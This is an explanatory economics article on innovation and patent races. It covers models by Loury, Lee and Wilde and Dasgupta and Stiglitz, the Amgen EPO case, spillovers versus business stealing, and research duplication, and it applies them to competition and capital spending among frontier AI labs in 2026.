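# The economics of innovation races and competition between frontier AI firms

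## What is an innovation race?

An innovation race is a contest in which several firms pay for research and the first to succeed gets most or all of the reward. Economists also call it a patent race, because a patent is the clearest example of such a reward. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces the mathematical study of these races to papers by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. Economists have since used race models to ask whether rivals spend too much on research and whether a leader can shut the others out. In 2026, some economists applied these models to frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available.

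### The race for the EPO gene

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. People with kidney failure make too little of it and become chronically anemic. In the early 1980s several biotechnology companies were trying to clone the human gene for EPO. A company that had the gene could produce the hormone in cell cultures instead of extracting traces of it from urine. Saris (1989), the magistrate who tried the later patent case, *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, described a "highly competitive race". Amgen, a young Californian company, won when a team led by its scientist Fu-Kuen Lin found the gene in the autumn of 1983. Amgen's *People & Culture* (2015) describes a two-year search among 1.5 million fragments of DNA. Genetics Institute, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, isolated the same gene by a similar technique in mid-1984. The trial and appeal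 courts give slightly different dates, but both put Genetics Institute eight or nine months behind Amgen.

Those months largely decided the outcome. The patent office granted Lin's patent in 1987. In March 1991 a federal appeals court upheld it and struck down a rival patent that Genetics Institute held on purified EPO. Lourie (1991), in *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, reasoned for the court that nobody could properly conceive of the gene's sequence before isolating it, and Lin had isolated it first. The ruling gave Amgen a monopoly on a market that might reach $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds Amgen's Patent on Anemia Drug* (1991). Amgen's shares rose $12 that day, to $113, while Genetics Institute's fell $21.75, more than a third of their value, to $40.25. In BioCentury's *Amgen, Genetics Institute news* (1994), Genetics Institute's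 general counsel was still complaining that the company had earned far less than it was due in the United States.

The story contains all the parts of a race model. The players are Amgen, Genetics Institute and the other companies that tried, including Biogen. The prize is the profit the winner expects, which is much less than the sales. One analyst expected Amgen to keep 25% of that $400 million after tax, or about $100 million a year. Each player chooses how much to spend for a chance of getting there first. The last part is the loser's payoff, which Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, sets at zero when patent protection is perfect and at a positive sum smaller than the prize when the loser can profit by imitation. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), ordinary competition becomes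 a race when payoffs jump sharply at the moment of discovery, so that a firm that comes in slightly late earns far less than the winner.

### The discovery rate

Economists model a firm's chance of success as a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds, given that nobody has yet. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm has about a 0.14% chance of making the discovery on any one day (0.5 divided by 365). Those daily chances compound to 39% over a year, and after two years there is a 37% chance that the firm is still searching. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or two years.

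In the simplest models the rate depends only on what the firm is spending now, so past search doesn't bring the discovery any closer. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year expects to wait two more years, even if it has already searched for four. Races are easy to calculate in these models because the rates of independent rivals add up. Two such firms have a combined rate of 1.0, so one of them makes the discovery after one year on average, and each wins half the time. If one firm doubles its rate, the combined rate rises to 1.5, the average wait drops to eight months, and the faster firm wins with probability 1.0/1.5, or two thirds.

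The drawback of the memoryless race is that past research has no effect on the chance of discovery, which Doraszelski regards as a severe restriction. The EPO case supports his objection. Edward Fritsch of Genetics Institute had the outline of a search strategy in 1981, but the trial court judged that its success was then mere speculation, partly because nobody knew enough of the hormone's amino acid sequence to design good probes. By 1983 Lin had the sequence data, and an expert witness put the chance of finding the gene at no more than 50%. The discovery rate had plainly risen as knowledge accumulated. Doraszelski's own model therefore gives the rate two terms, one for current effort and one for accumulated knowledge. Setting the second term to zero brings back the memoryless race. Economists still start from that simple case because they can solve it by hand, whereas Doraszelski needed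 a computer to approximate his solution numerically.

### Nash equilibrium

How much a firm should spend depends on what its rival spends, and the rival faces the same problem. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two firms are after a drug that is worth $100 million to the first and nothing to the second. Each can run a normal program, which costs $10 million a year and yields a discovery rate of 0.5, or a crash program, which costs $35 million a year and yields a rate of 1.0. The interest rate is 10%. For rates that stay constant, Fudenberg and colleagues derive a short formula for each of two equal firms, and it extends directly to unequal ones:

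expected profit = (own discovery rate × prize − yearly cost) ÷ (interest rate + both firms' discovery rates)

The numerator is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts. The denominator accounts for how soon the race will end and for the lower value of money received later. If both firms run normal programs, each expects a profit of (0.5 × 100 − 10) ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or $36.4 million. The table gives one firm's expected profit in all four cases.

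| | Rival runs a normal program | Rival runs a crash program |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm runs a normal program** | $36.4 million | $25.0 million |
| **Firm runs a crash program** | $40.6 million | $31.0 million |

The crash program pays better whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to run one. Each then expects $31.0 million. Both firms would be better off if both ran normal programs, but a firm that runs one while its rival runs a crash program expects only $25.0 million.

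The result depends on the cost of the crash program. If it costs $45 million a year, a firm does best with a normal program when its rival runs a normal program ($36.4 million, against $34.4 million with a crash program), and with a crash program when its rival runs a crash program ($26.2 million, against $25.0 million with a normal one). There are then two equilibria, a slow race and a fast one, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the crash program costs $50 million a year, a normal program is the better choice whatever the rival does.

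This shows only that the fast race is bad for the firms. Two crash programs deliver the drug in six months on average, compared with a year for two normal programs, and patients might well think that getting it six months sooner is worth the extra money.

### Private and social value

The private value of a discovery is what it earns the firm that makes it, and its social value is what everyone gains from it, including rivals and customers. According to *Distributional Competition* (2026), the two differ in a race because the firm values the full patent prize, while a planner acting for society would value only how much sooner the discovery comes than rivals would have made it. Winning brought Amgen years of monopoly profit. If Genetics Institute would have found the gene in mid-1984 anyway, Amgen's research gave the world that gene eight or nine months early. Those months may have been worth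 a great deal, since more than 80,000 dialysis patients were taking Amgen's drug by 1991, but the patent system doesn't ensure that the prize matches their worth.

One reason for the gap is business stealing, the part of a firm's gain from innovating that comes at its rivals' expense. The share prices of March 1991 roughly illustrate it. The court's decision created no new medicine, yet it added about $475 million to Amgen's market value in a day, while Genetics Institute lost a third of its own. Some of Amgen's gain presumably came from customers, who had lost the prospect of a second seller. Business stealing leads firms to do more research than is best for society.

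Spillovers have the opposite effect. A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that others use without paying for it. The firm earns nothing from that use, so it has no reason to count it when setting its budget. Appropriability is how much of an innovation's value the innovator can keep, and patents exist to raise it. On average it appears to be very low. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations.

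Which force is stronger is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a rival's research can help and hurt a firm at once. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, separated the two effects with data on nearly 2,000 listed American firms. They used patents to measure how similar each pair of firms was in technology, and the industries the firms sold in to measure how closely they competed. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity. Research by competitors in the same market lowered its value, but by less. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 14% to the firm that spends it and 58% to society. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return for the whole economy, so their costs include failed and duplicated projects. Their baseline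 estimate is over $10 of benefit for each dollar of research. This is too generous because it credits formal research with all productivity growth, but they found that the return stays high after they correct for this.

So the usual worry in innovation policy is too little research. However, both figures are averages across many industries, and business stealing is likely to be worst in a patent race between close rivals. Races in particular markets can be wasteful even when the average return is high.

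### Schumpeter and Arrow

Race models grew out of an older dispute about what kind of market produces innovation. In the 1940s, Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power drive it. Two decades later, Kenneth Arrow argued that competition does. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, says only that these views are "often associated" with the two men. That caution is fair in Schumpeter's case because, as Mookherjee and Ray point out, he made competition through new products central to his idea of "creative destruction" and defended monopoly because it protects the profits that make innovation worth attempting. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, accepted this point about appropriability as the one good argument for monopoly. But he also argued that the profits a monopolist already earns weaken its motive to invent something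 that would displace them (the replacement effect). Neither man had a model in which several firms pursue the same discovery and react to each other. The race literature supplied such models, but they did not settle the dispute. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the theory, concludes that more competitive markets generally give stronger incentives to innovate when the innovator gets exclusive rights, and generally weaker ones when it does not.

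### The frontier labs

*The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from mid-2026, counts only ten AI labs working at scale. Five are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Four are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax), and one, Mistral, is French. The order at the top changes often. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's new model third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

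Frontier AI firms mostly sell the use of their models. Businesses pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and programmers pay for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also has a very large consumer audience for ChatGPT, which it hopes to support with advertising. By mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at an estimated $60 billion a year. The Chinese labs have mostly published open weights, which let anyone run or change their models, so much of the income from those models goes to the companies that host them.

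The largest expense is computing. *Fortune* (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, put planned capital spending for the year at up to $205 billion for Alphabet and up to $145 billion for Meta, though that money also supports their other businesses. Labs short of chips rent them, sometimes from a competitor. *The Warring States Period* gives the headline terms of two such deals with SpaceX, in which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 chips and Alphabet pays $920 million a month for 110,000. A reader's reply to the essay estimates that Alphabet's price is about four times that of an ordinary long-term contract. In a race model, a firm that pays such a premium to have chips now is buying a higher discovery rate. Labs also compete for people, and Meta has recruited researchers with pay comparable to that of star athletes. SpaceX acquired Cursor,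 a coding software company whose data was used to train Grok 4.5. SpaceX can also put its rental income toward more training runs, the long computations that produce new models.

People call the competition between frontier AI firms a race partly because the firms behave as if coming second would be ruinous. The essay suggests that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sees winning as existential. A more specific reason is recursive self-improvement. The first lab whose models can substantially speed up AI research might use them to build better models, attract the capital and talent, and never lose the lead. Without such a breakthrough, the essay predicts that different labs will keep taking the lead.

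Economists can leave open the disputed question of whether there is a single prize to win by making it a parameter in the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a formula in which one parameter sets how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of the prize. At zero, the prize is a lottery in which speed doesn't help, while at very high values the first lab to arrive almost always wins. At values in between, the first lab has an advantage but can still lose, for instance because customers can switch to a later model. In the paper's worked case, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. The formula depends only on the gaps between arrival dates, so a two-year lead would raise the chance to about 75%.

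## Do racing firms spend too much and move too fast?

The two drug companies in the earlier example both ran crash programs, although both would have earned more from normal ones. Economists worked out how far that result generalizes in three papers published in 1979 and 1980. In all three, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm chooses only once how much to invest and cannot respond later to a rival's progress.

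### Paying at the start or paying until someone wins

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, supposed that each firm makes one payment for research at the start. The payment buys a constant discovery rate, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury reached four conclusions about identical firms in such a race:

- Once there are two firms, each additional rival reduces what every firm spends. The discovery still comes sooner, because the newcomer adds more to the combined discovery rate than the others take away.
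- For any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society.
- If a research program is inefficient below some minimum size, too many firms enter.
- The firms that enter then run programs smaller than the efficient size.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed only how firms pay in Loury's model. Their firms may owe a fixed sum on entry, but they also pay a yearly sum until one succeeds. Yearly spending per firm now rises with the number of rivals, and the firms that enter run programs larger than the efficient size. Loury's conclusions about overspending and excessive entry still hold. The discovery again comes sooner with more rivals, this time because there are more firms and each works faster.

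The formula for yearly payments is the one used for the two drug companies, and the formula for a single payment is slightly different. Let x be a firm's spending, h the discovery rate it buys, V the prize and r the interest rate.

One payment: expected profit = hV ÷ (r + total discovery rate) − x

Yearly payments: expected profit = (hV − x) ÷ (r + total discovery rate)

Suppose the prize is $20 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm's discovery rate h is 0.2 times the square root of its spending x, in billions of dollars. A firm must then spend four times as much to double its discovery rate. The table shows each firm's spending in the Nash equilibrium.

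| Firms | One payment, per firm | Average wait | Yearly payment, per firm | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.9 billion | 3.6 years | $1.0 billion | 5.0 years |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | 1.6 years | $2.1 billion | 1.7 years |
| 3 | $2.1 billion | 1.2 years | $2.7 billion | 1.0 year |
| 4 | $1.8 billion | 0.9 years | $3.0 billion | 0.7 years |

When firms pay at the start, they can't recover the money whether they win or lose. Another rival makes a firm's last million dollars less likely to win the prize, but the firm still pays the full amount, so firms spend less. (Going from one firm to two raises a firm's spending instead, because a lone firm has nobody to beat.) When firms pay by the year, a rival that shortens the race also shortens the time everyone has to pay.

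*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that, in the yearly case, a firm raises its discovery rate until the cost of raising it further equals the prize minus the profit it expects from staying in the race. That profit is subtracted because a firm that succeeds gives up the prospects it had while searching. With a prize of $20.0 billion, a lone firm that expects $10.0 billion from continuing to search gains only $10.0 billion from success today. Each of three rivals expects $3.6 billion, so it gains $16.4 billion from success and will pay more to speed up its search.

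The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is about total spending and the other is about yearly spending. Vickers warns that in Lee and Wilde's race, a firm's expected total spending can fall even as its yearly spending rises. Here, a lone firm spends $1.0 billion a year for five years on average, or $5.0 billion in total, while each of three rivals spends $2.7 billion a year for about one year, or $2.7 billion in total.

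Real research budgets include both upfront and ongoing costs. Frontier labs, for example, commit to data centers years ahead and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. Vickers sketched a model in which firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until one firm wins, but could not establish whether another rival would raise or lower either kind of spending. So the theory gives no firm prediction about how one more competitor would change a lab's budget.

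Letting firms revise their spending during the race adds less than one might expect. In Jennifer Reinganum's model of this kind, from the early 1980s, spending rises over time. Vickers attributed the rise partly to the model's discounting of future costs but not the future prize, and partly to its fixed end date. Vickers found that when the prize is also discounted and the end date is pushed ever further away, firms spend at the same constant rate as in Lee and Wilde's model, as one would expect in a memoryless race.

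*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980), the third of the early papers, compares a market that anyone can enter with a planner who chooses both the number of laboratories and the effort of each. They concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, "possibly" past the social optimum, and that the market may do research too fast while taking too few risks. But Vickers explains that if each firm ignores its own small effect on the total discovery rate, every laboratory works at the efficient intensity, and the market may have too many laboratories or too few.

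Research rivalry doesn't lead to overspending in every model either. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, firms choose both how many projects to run and how much effort to put into each. Total research doesn't depend on the number of firms, and it is below the social optimum.

### What the race costs the firms

The yearly case with three rivals shows how large the loss to the firms can be. Each firm spends $2.7 billion a year and has a discovery rate of about 0.33 a year. Its expected gain is 0.33 × $20 billion, or about $6.6 billion a year, which leaves $3.9 billion after spending. Dividing by 1.09 (the interest rate of 0.10 plus a total discovery rate of 0.99) gives a value of $3.6 billion per firm. The three together are worth $10.7 billion.

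If the three firms agreed on the spending that maximizes their joint value, each would spend only $0.44 billion a year. The total discovery rate would fall to 0.4, the average wait would rise from 1.0 year to 2.5 years, and their joint value would rise to $13.3 billion. Racing therefore costs them $2.6 billion, because the extra research costs $4.8 billion and getting the prize about 18 months earlier is worth only $2.2 billion in present value.

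Under the joint plan, each firm expects $4.4 billion. If one firm secretly raised its spending to $2.1 billion a year, it would expect $5.6 billion, and the other two would expect only $3.4 billion each. So the plan is not a Nash equilibrium, and the firms would need some way to enforce it.

Loury's other source of waste, too many entrants, appears once entry is expensive. Suppose each firm must first pay $3 billion to set up. Three firms enter because each still expects a profit of about $0.6 billion, and a fourth stays out because it would lose about $0.4 billion. The three firms together are worth only $1.7 billion. One firm with no rivals would be worth $7.0 billion, even though it would take five years on average to innovate instead of one.

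### When the same race is too slow

So far we have assumed that the discovery is worth exactly as much to society as to the winner. The only distortion is then business stealing, which makes the race too fast.

The winner of a race cannot charge for some of the benefits it creates, such as spillovers and customers' gains beyond the price they pay. This encourages firms to spend too little and move too slowly, while other incentives encourage them to spend too much and move too fast. Whether a race is too fast or too slow overall depends on which effect is larger.

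In the example the comparison is easy to make. For three firms, the best spending per firm from society's point of view satisfies

value to society = 10√x + 30x

with all amounts in billions of dollars. If the discovery is worth $20 billion to society, the best x is $0.44 billion, as in the joint plan. The race produces an x of $2.7 billion, which would be right for a discovery worth about $97 billion. Above that figure the same race is too slow. For a discovery worth $200 billion, each firm ought to spend $5.9 billion a year, more than twice what racing leads it to spend.

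This race runs at the right speed when the prize is about a fifth of the discovery's value to society. That fraction is specific to this example and depends on the number of rivals. With two firms, the race is too slow if the discovery is worth more than $57 billion; with four, the threshold is $138 billion. More rivals therefore make excessive speed more likely, but only if the discovery's social value is modest compared with the prize. William Nordhaus estimates that American innovators keep about 2.2% of the surplus they create. At that rate, this discovery would be worth about $900 billion, and even a race among four firms would be much too slow.

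The calculation also assumes that the speed of the work doesn't affect the discovery's value. If working faster makes a product less safe, its social value falls, which strengthens the case that racing firms move too fast.

A race can therefore be too fast for the firms and too slow for everyone else. Among the newer models of AI competition, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares racing labs with a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out consumers' gains and the losses a catastrophe would impose on outsiders, so the comparison cannot show what speed would be best for society. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms has no direct cost of development, so it cannot show whether firms spend too much, though it can show when they go too fast for their own safety.

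### Which error is larger in practice?

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) introduced the method that Lucking and colleagues later used to separate spillovers from business stealing. The original sample covered 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001.

Bloom and colleagues measured how close each pair of firms was in technology and in sales. For each firm, they then calculated two weighted totals of all other firms' accumulated research, one giving more weight to firms with similar patents and the other to firms with similar sales. Many firms faced a lot of one kind of research and little of the other, so the researchers could distinguish the effects of the two kinds.

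Cause and effect were still hard to separate, because a promising new field might lead every firm in it to do more research and also make them all more productive, without any of them learning from the others. Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax credits for research to get around this. When a state made research cheaper, firms with laboratories there did more of it for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of their field. The economists could then see what happened to other firms that shared those firms' technology or customers.

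Bloom and colleagues found both effects, but spillovers were considerably larger. They estimated that the social return to research was at least twice the private return. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches where few others could use their findings.

The update by Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and estimated returns of 14% to the firm and 58% to society. They say that if the rivalry effect had been stronger than the spillover effect, the usual view would have been wrong and research spending would have looked like an "arms race". An earlier version, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to four. These data show no sign that business stealing had been growing relative to spillovers.

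In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Charles Jones and John Williams estimated how much the United States as a whole should spend on research. They started from a social return of about 30%, which they considered conservative. Returns fall as spending grows, so they reasoned that a country should keep adding research until the return drops to what other investments earn. They concluded that the best level of American research spending was at least two to four times the actual level.

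Their later paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), is closer to the race literature because it includes forces that could cause overspending, such as business stealing and duplicated work. The model economy still did too little research in most of the cases they tried. The exceptions combined heavy duplication with a high interest rate.

Together these studies are good evidence that countries as a whole spend too little on research. But their results are averages, so they are much weaker evidence about a particular race. The data used by Lucking and colleagues also end before today's frontier labs were selling competing models.

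### AI capital spending

The worry about overspending is now most pressing for AI because spending has grown so quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 (*Tom's Hardware*, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*). *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year and Microsoft about $170 billion. Adding the upper figures for Alphabet and Meta brings the four companies' planned spending to about $740 billion.

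Their commitments extend much further into the future. These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (*The Next Web*, October 2026). The total includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. By then, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

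These totals should not be used as x in a race model, because x is money spent on reaching the discovery first, and a data center can also serve paying customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three uses of a lab's chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. In its full-speed scenario, 50% of the computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety, and 45% to customers. Those shares are assumptions, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on a split that the spending totals don't show.

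The commitments also don't fully match either way of paying. A 30-year lease resembles Loury's single payment, because the company owes the rent even if a rival wins next year. But a company that falls behind in AI can rent out its chips, whereas a laboratory built for one drug may be useless after another firm patents it. SpaceX already rents chips to Anthropic and Alphabet. The loss from coming second therefore depends on the rental price of computing at that point, which could fall sharply if several companies had spare capacity at once.

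Whether the models will earn enough to pay for all this is uncertain. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, points out that chip companies have already collected large revenues from the boom, but it is unclear how companies that make models and applications will profit. It raises the possibility that cheap, interchangeable models will be good enough for a large share of customers. Having the best model would then be worth less than the labs expect, which would hurt their investors but let customers keep more of the benefit.

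CNAS also draws attention to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The resulting sales look like demand, but the supplier partly funded them. In November 2026 the Bank of England similarly described AI financing across the sector as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank was concerned that trouble in one part of this financing network would spread to others, a risk that race models leave out.

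Investors became more doubtful that autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (*The Next Web*, November 2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (*24/7 Wall St.*, December 2026). Share prices reflect what investors expect to keep, so the fall doesn't show that the race is wasteful for society. The example above shows that a race can lower the firms' joint value and still be too slow for society. The fall had other causes as well. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) listed worries about financing and returns, along with the fear that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

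There is also evidence that demand is real. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). This makes the labs' spending look sounder, though part of it could still be wasted on beating each other to models that customers would have had a few months later anyway.

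### How to tell racing waste from a sound bet

The most useful data would show how each lab divides its computing between research and serving customers, what it charges those customers, and what serving them costs. If new data centers mostly serve customers who pay more than the service costs, the investment is mostly an ordinary bet on demand. If most of the new capacity goes into training runs to match a rival's latest model, the race explains more of the investment. Revenue figures would need to exclude sales the seller financed. Rental prices for older chips would also help, since they indicate what the equipment is worth to someone who isn't trying to be first.

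Even complete accounts would not show why labs spend what they do on research. A lab might double its training budget because a rival had pulled ahead, or because both labs had learned that larger models sell better. Bloom and colleagues solved the same problem with tax credits. For AI, an economist could use delays in connecting data centers to the electricity grid. If a utility held up one lab's new site for a year for reasons unrelated to AI, the lab's rivals would, in Lee and Wilde's model, spend less on research because competition had weakened. If the rivals were investing only because of their own customers, they would have no reason to cut back, and might even expand to serve customers the delayed lab had to turn away.

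That test would show whether rivalry drives the spending, but society's return also depends on what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Economists could estimate this gain from how much customers cut their use when prices rise, or from how much money they would accept to give up a model for a month. They would also need to know how much sooner each advance came because of the race.

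## Do rivals duplicate each other's research?

The race models described so far add up rivals' discovery rates, which treats their chances of success as independent. That is reasonable only if each firm takes a different approach. Amgen and Genetics Institute found the EPO gene with similar techniques. If those techniques had not worked, both companies would have failed, and the second would have added almost nothing to the chance that someone would find the gene.

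### Repetition, crowding and parallel search

"Duplication" can mean several things. The simplest is repetition, where two firms run the same experiment and the second learns what the first already knew. This is a waste unless someone needs the confirmation, and it happens because firms keep their results secret. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, observe that competitors often have to work through the same intermediate steps without knowing what the others have found.

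Crowding occurs when firms choose the same approach but carry it out separately. The second team's work has some value because it may finish sooner or avoid a mistake the first one makes, but it doesn't help if the approach itself cannot succeed.

In parallel search, firms try different approaches to the same problem. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare this to holding a portfolio of investments. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so society generally does best to pursue several, unless the greater efficiency of one large project outweighs the benefit of spreading the risk.

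It is hard to tell from the historical record how much rivals duplicate each other's research. The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases in which several teams independently made the same discovery, which he called "multiples". These cases leave out the teams that tried and failed, so they understate how much effort overlapped. They also don't prove that the overlap was wasteful, because a society that sensibly backed several teams would sometimes see two of them succeed. The important question is whether rivals choose approaches that are more alike than they should be.

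### Why both labs choose the same approach

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $1 billion, and each has time to try only one approach. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B, independently, with probability 0.3. If an approach works, it works for every lab that tries it, and if both labs succeed, they split the prize. The table shows one lab's expected winnings.

| | Rival tries A | Rival tries B |
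|---|---|---|
| **Lab tries A** | $250 million | $425 million |
| **Lab tries B** | $225 million | $150 million |

If both labs try A, each has a 0.5 chance of winning half the prize, for an expected $250 million. A lab that switches to B wins the whole prize if B works and A doesn't (probability 0.15) and half of it if both work (also 0.15), for an expected $225 million. So both labs choose A. The chance that anyone succeeds is then 0.50, compared with 0.65 if each lab tried a different approach.

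By switching to B, a lab would lose $25 million and its rival would gain $175 million, because the rival would no longer have to share the prize when only A works. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that firms crowd into similar projects because they have no reason to count this benefit to their rivals. In their general model, similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and more unusual projects cost more. Rivals choose projects that are too similar even though the winner receives the full social value of its discovery, so an inadequate prize cannot explain the result. Dasgupta and Maskin thought the most important moral concerned their own profession, in which academics "work on projects which are far too similar!"

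The labs in the example crowd onto A only because B is a worse bet. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer correlated research in itself. If B's chance of working were above one third, one lab would switch to it without any encouragement. At 0.4, for instance, the lab on B would expect $300 million. Even then, both labs might pick the same approach by accident, since firms usually choose without consulting each other. Gabrovski (2018), in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, treats this lack of coordination as a separate problem.

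The race in the previous section was too fast for the firms but may have been good for customers. Duplicating research also hurts the firms. Two labs expect $650 million between them if one takes A and the other takes B, instead of $500 million if both take A. The lab on A could therefore pay the other to take B, and both would be better off. A research joint venture is one way to arrange this.

### When competition brings too much variety or risk

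Adding another rival can also end the crowding. If three labs all try A, each expects $167 million, while a lab that switches to B expects $200 million, so one switches. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model of which projects firms develop, more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both.

The extra variety may not be worth its cost. Suppose each attempt costs $160 million. Three separate labs would still enter, two trying A and one trying B. If they merged, the new company would drop the second attempt at A, which adds nothing in this example. It would also drop B, because raising the chance of success by 0.15 is worth only $150 million. If the discovery is worth no more to society than the $1 billion prize, the merged company is right to drop B, and competition produced too much variety.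 If the discovery is worth $2 billion to society, B is well worth trying, though the second attempt at A is still a waste.

Competition can also push firms toward risk. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a firm whose project will produce a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project just like it or a riskier one that will produce anything between 3 and 6. The average is 4.5 in either case. Society uses only the better of the two results, so it benefits from the wider range. The expected quality of the better result rises from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain of 0.22. But if the winner's reward equals the quality of its result, the firm that chooses the riskier project raises its expected reward by 0.28, of which 0.06 comes out of its rival's expected reward. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the firm will choose it even though the extra cost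 exceeds the benefit to society.

This result holds only if there is a reasonable chance of very good outcomes. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee likewise found that the gap between the risk firms take and the socially desirable level depends on skewness, or how lopsided the range of possible results is. Dasgupta and Stiglitz had earlier suggested that markets may take too few risks. The theory therefore gives stronger grounds for thinking that rivals' projects are too similar than for thinking that they are too risky.

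### Racing to the easier problem

A race can also distort firms' choice of which problems to work on. Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that firms race toward easy but less valuable discoveries. They also take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, explain the first problem with the example of a pandemic. Suppose a vaccine is worth $10 billion and a treatment $6 billion, but whichever comes second is worth only half as much because the first reduces the need for it. Getting the vaccine first yields $13 billion in total, and getting the treatment first yields $11 billion. Suppose also that the treatment is easier, with a discovery rate of 1.0 a year per firm, compared with 0.5 for the vaccine, and that the interest rate is 10%. Two rivals would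 both be content to start with the vaccine, which is also best for society. With three rivals, a firm does slightly better by switching to the treatment while the others work on the vaccine ($4.06 billion, against $4.03 billion). With more competitors, each firm is less likely to make the second discovery, so it cares more about making the first, whichever product that is.

Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the distortion from data on drug companies' Covid-19 projects in the first half of 2020, before large government subsidies could have had much effect. In the allocation that was best for society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Racing accounts for only a small part of the shortage of vaccine projects. Most of the shortage would have disappeared if companies could have kept the full value of their inventions. The estimates depend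 on the value assigned to each project in the model, but they suggest that companies' inability to capture that value did more harm than rivalry in this case.

Hopenhayn and Squintani studied how researchers crowd into "hot" problems, which have the highest expected return for each researcher. In their simplest example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. In a single period, the expected total value is 1.5 whether the two researchers split up or both work on the better problem. But they both choose the better problem, because each expects 0.75 from working on it together and only 0.375 from working on the other alone. If there is a second period, splitting up is better for society (2.55 in total, against 2.50), because researchers can still work on a good problem later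 if it remains unsolved. They crowd together anyway, since neither expects to get the full benefit of leaving the better problem.

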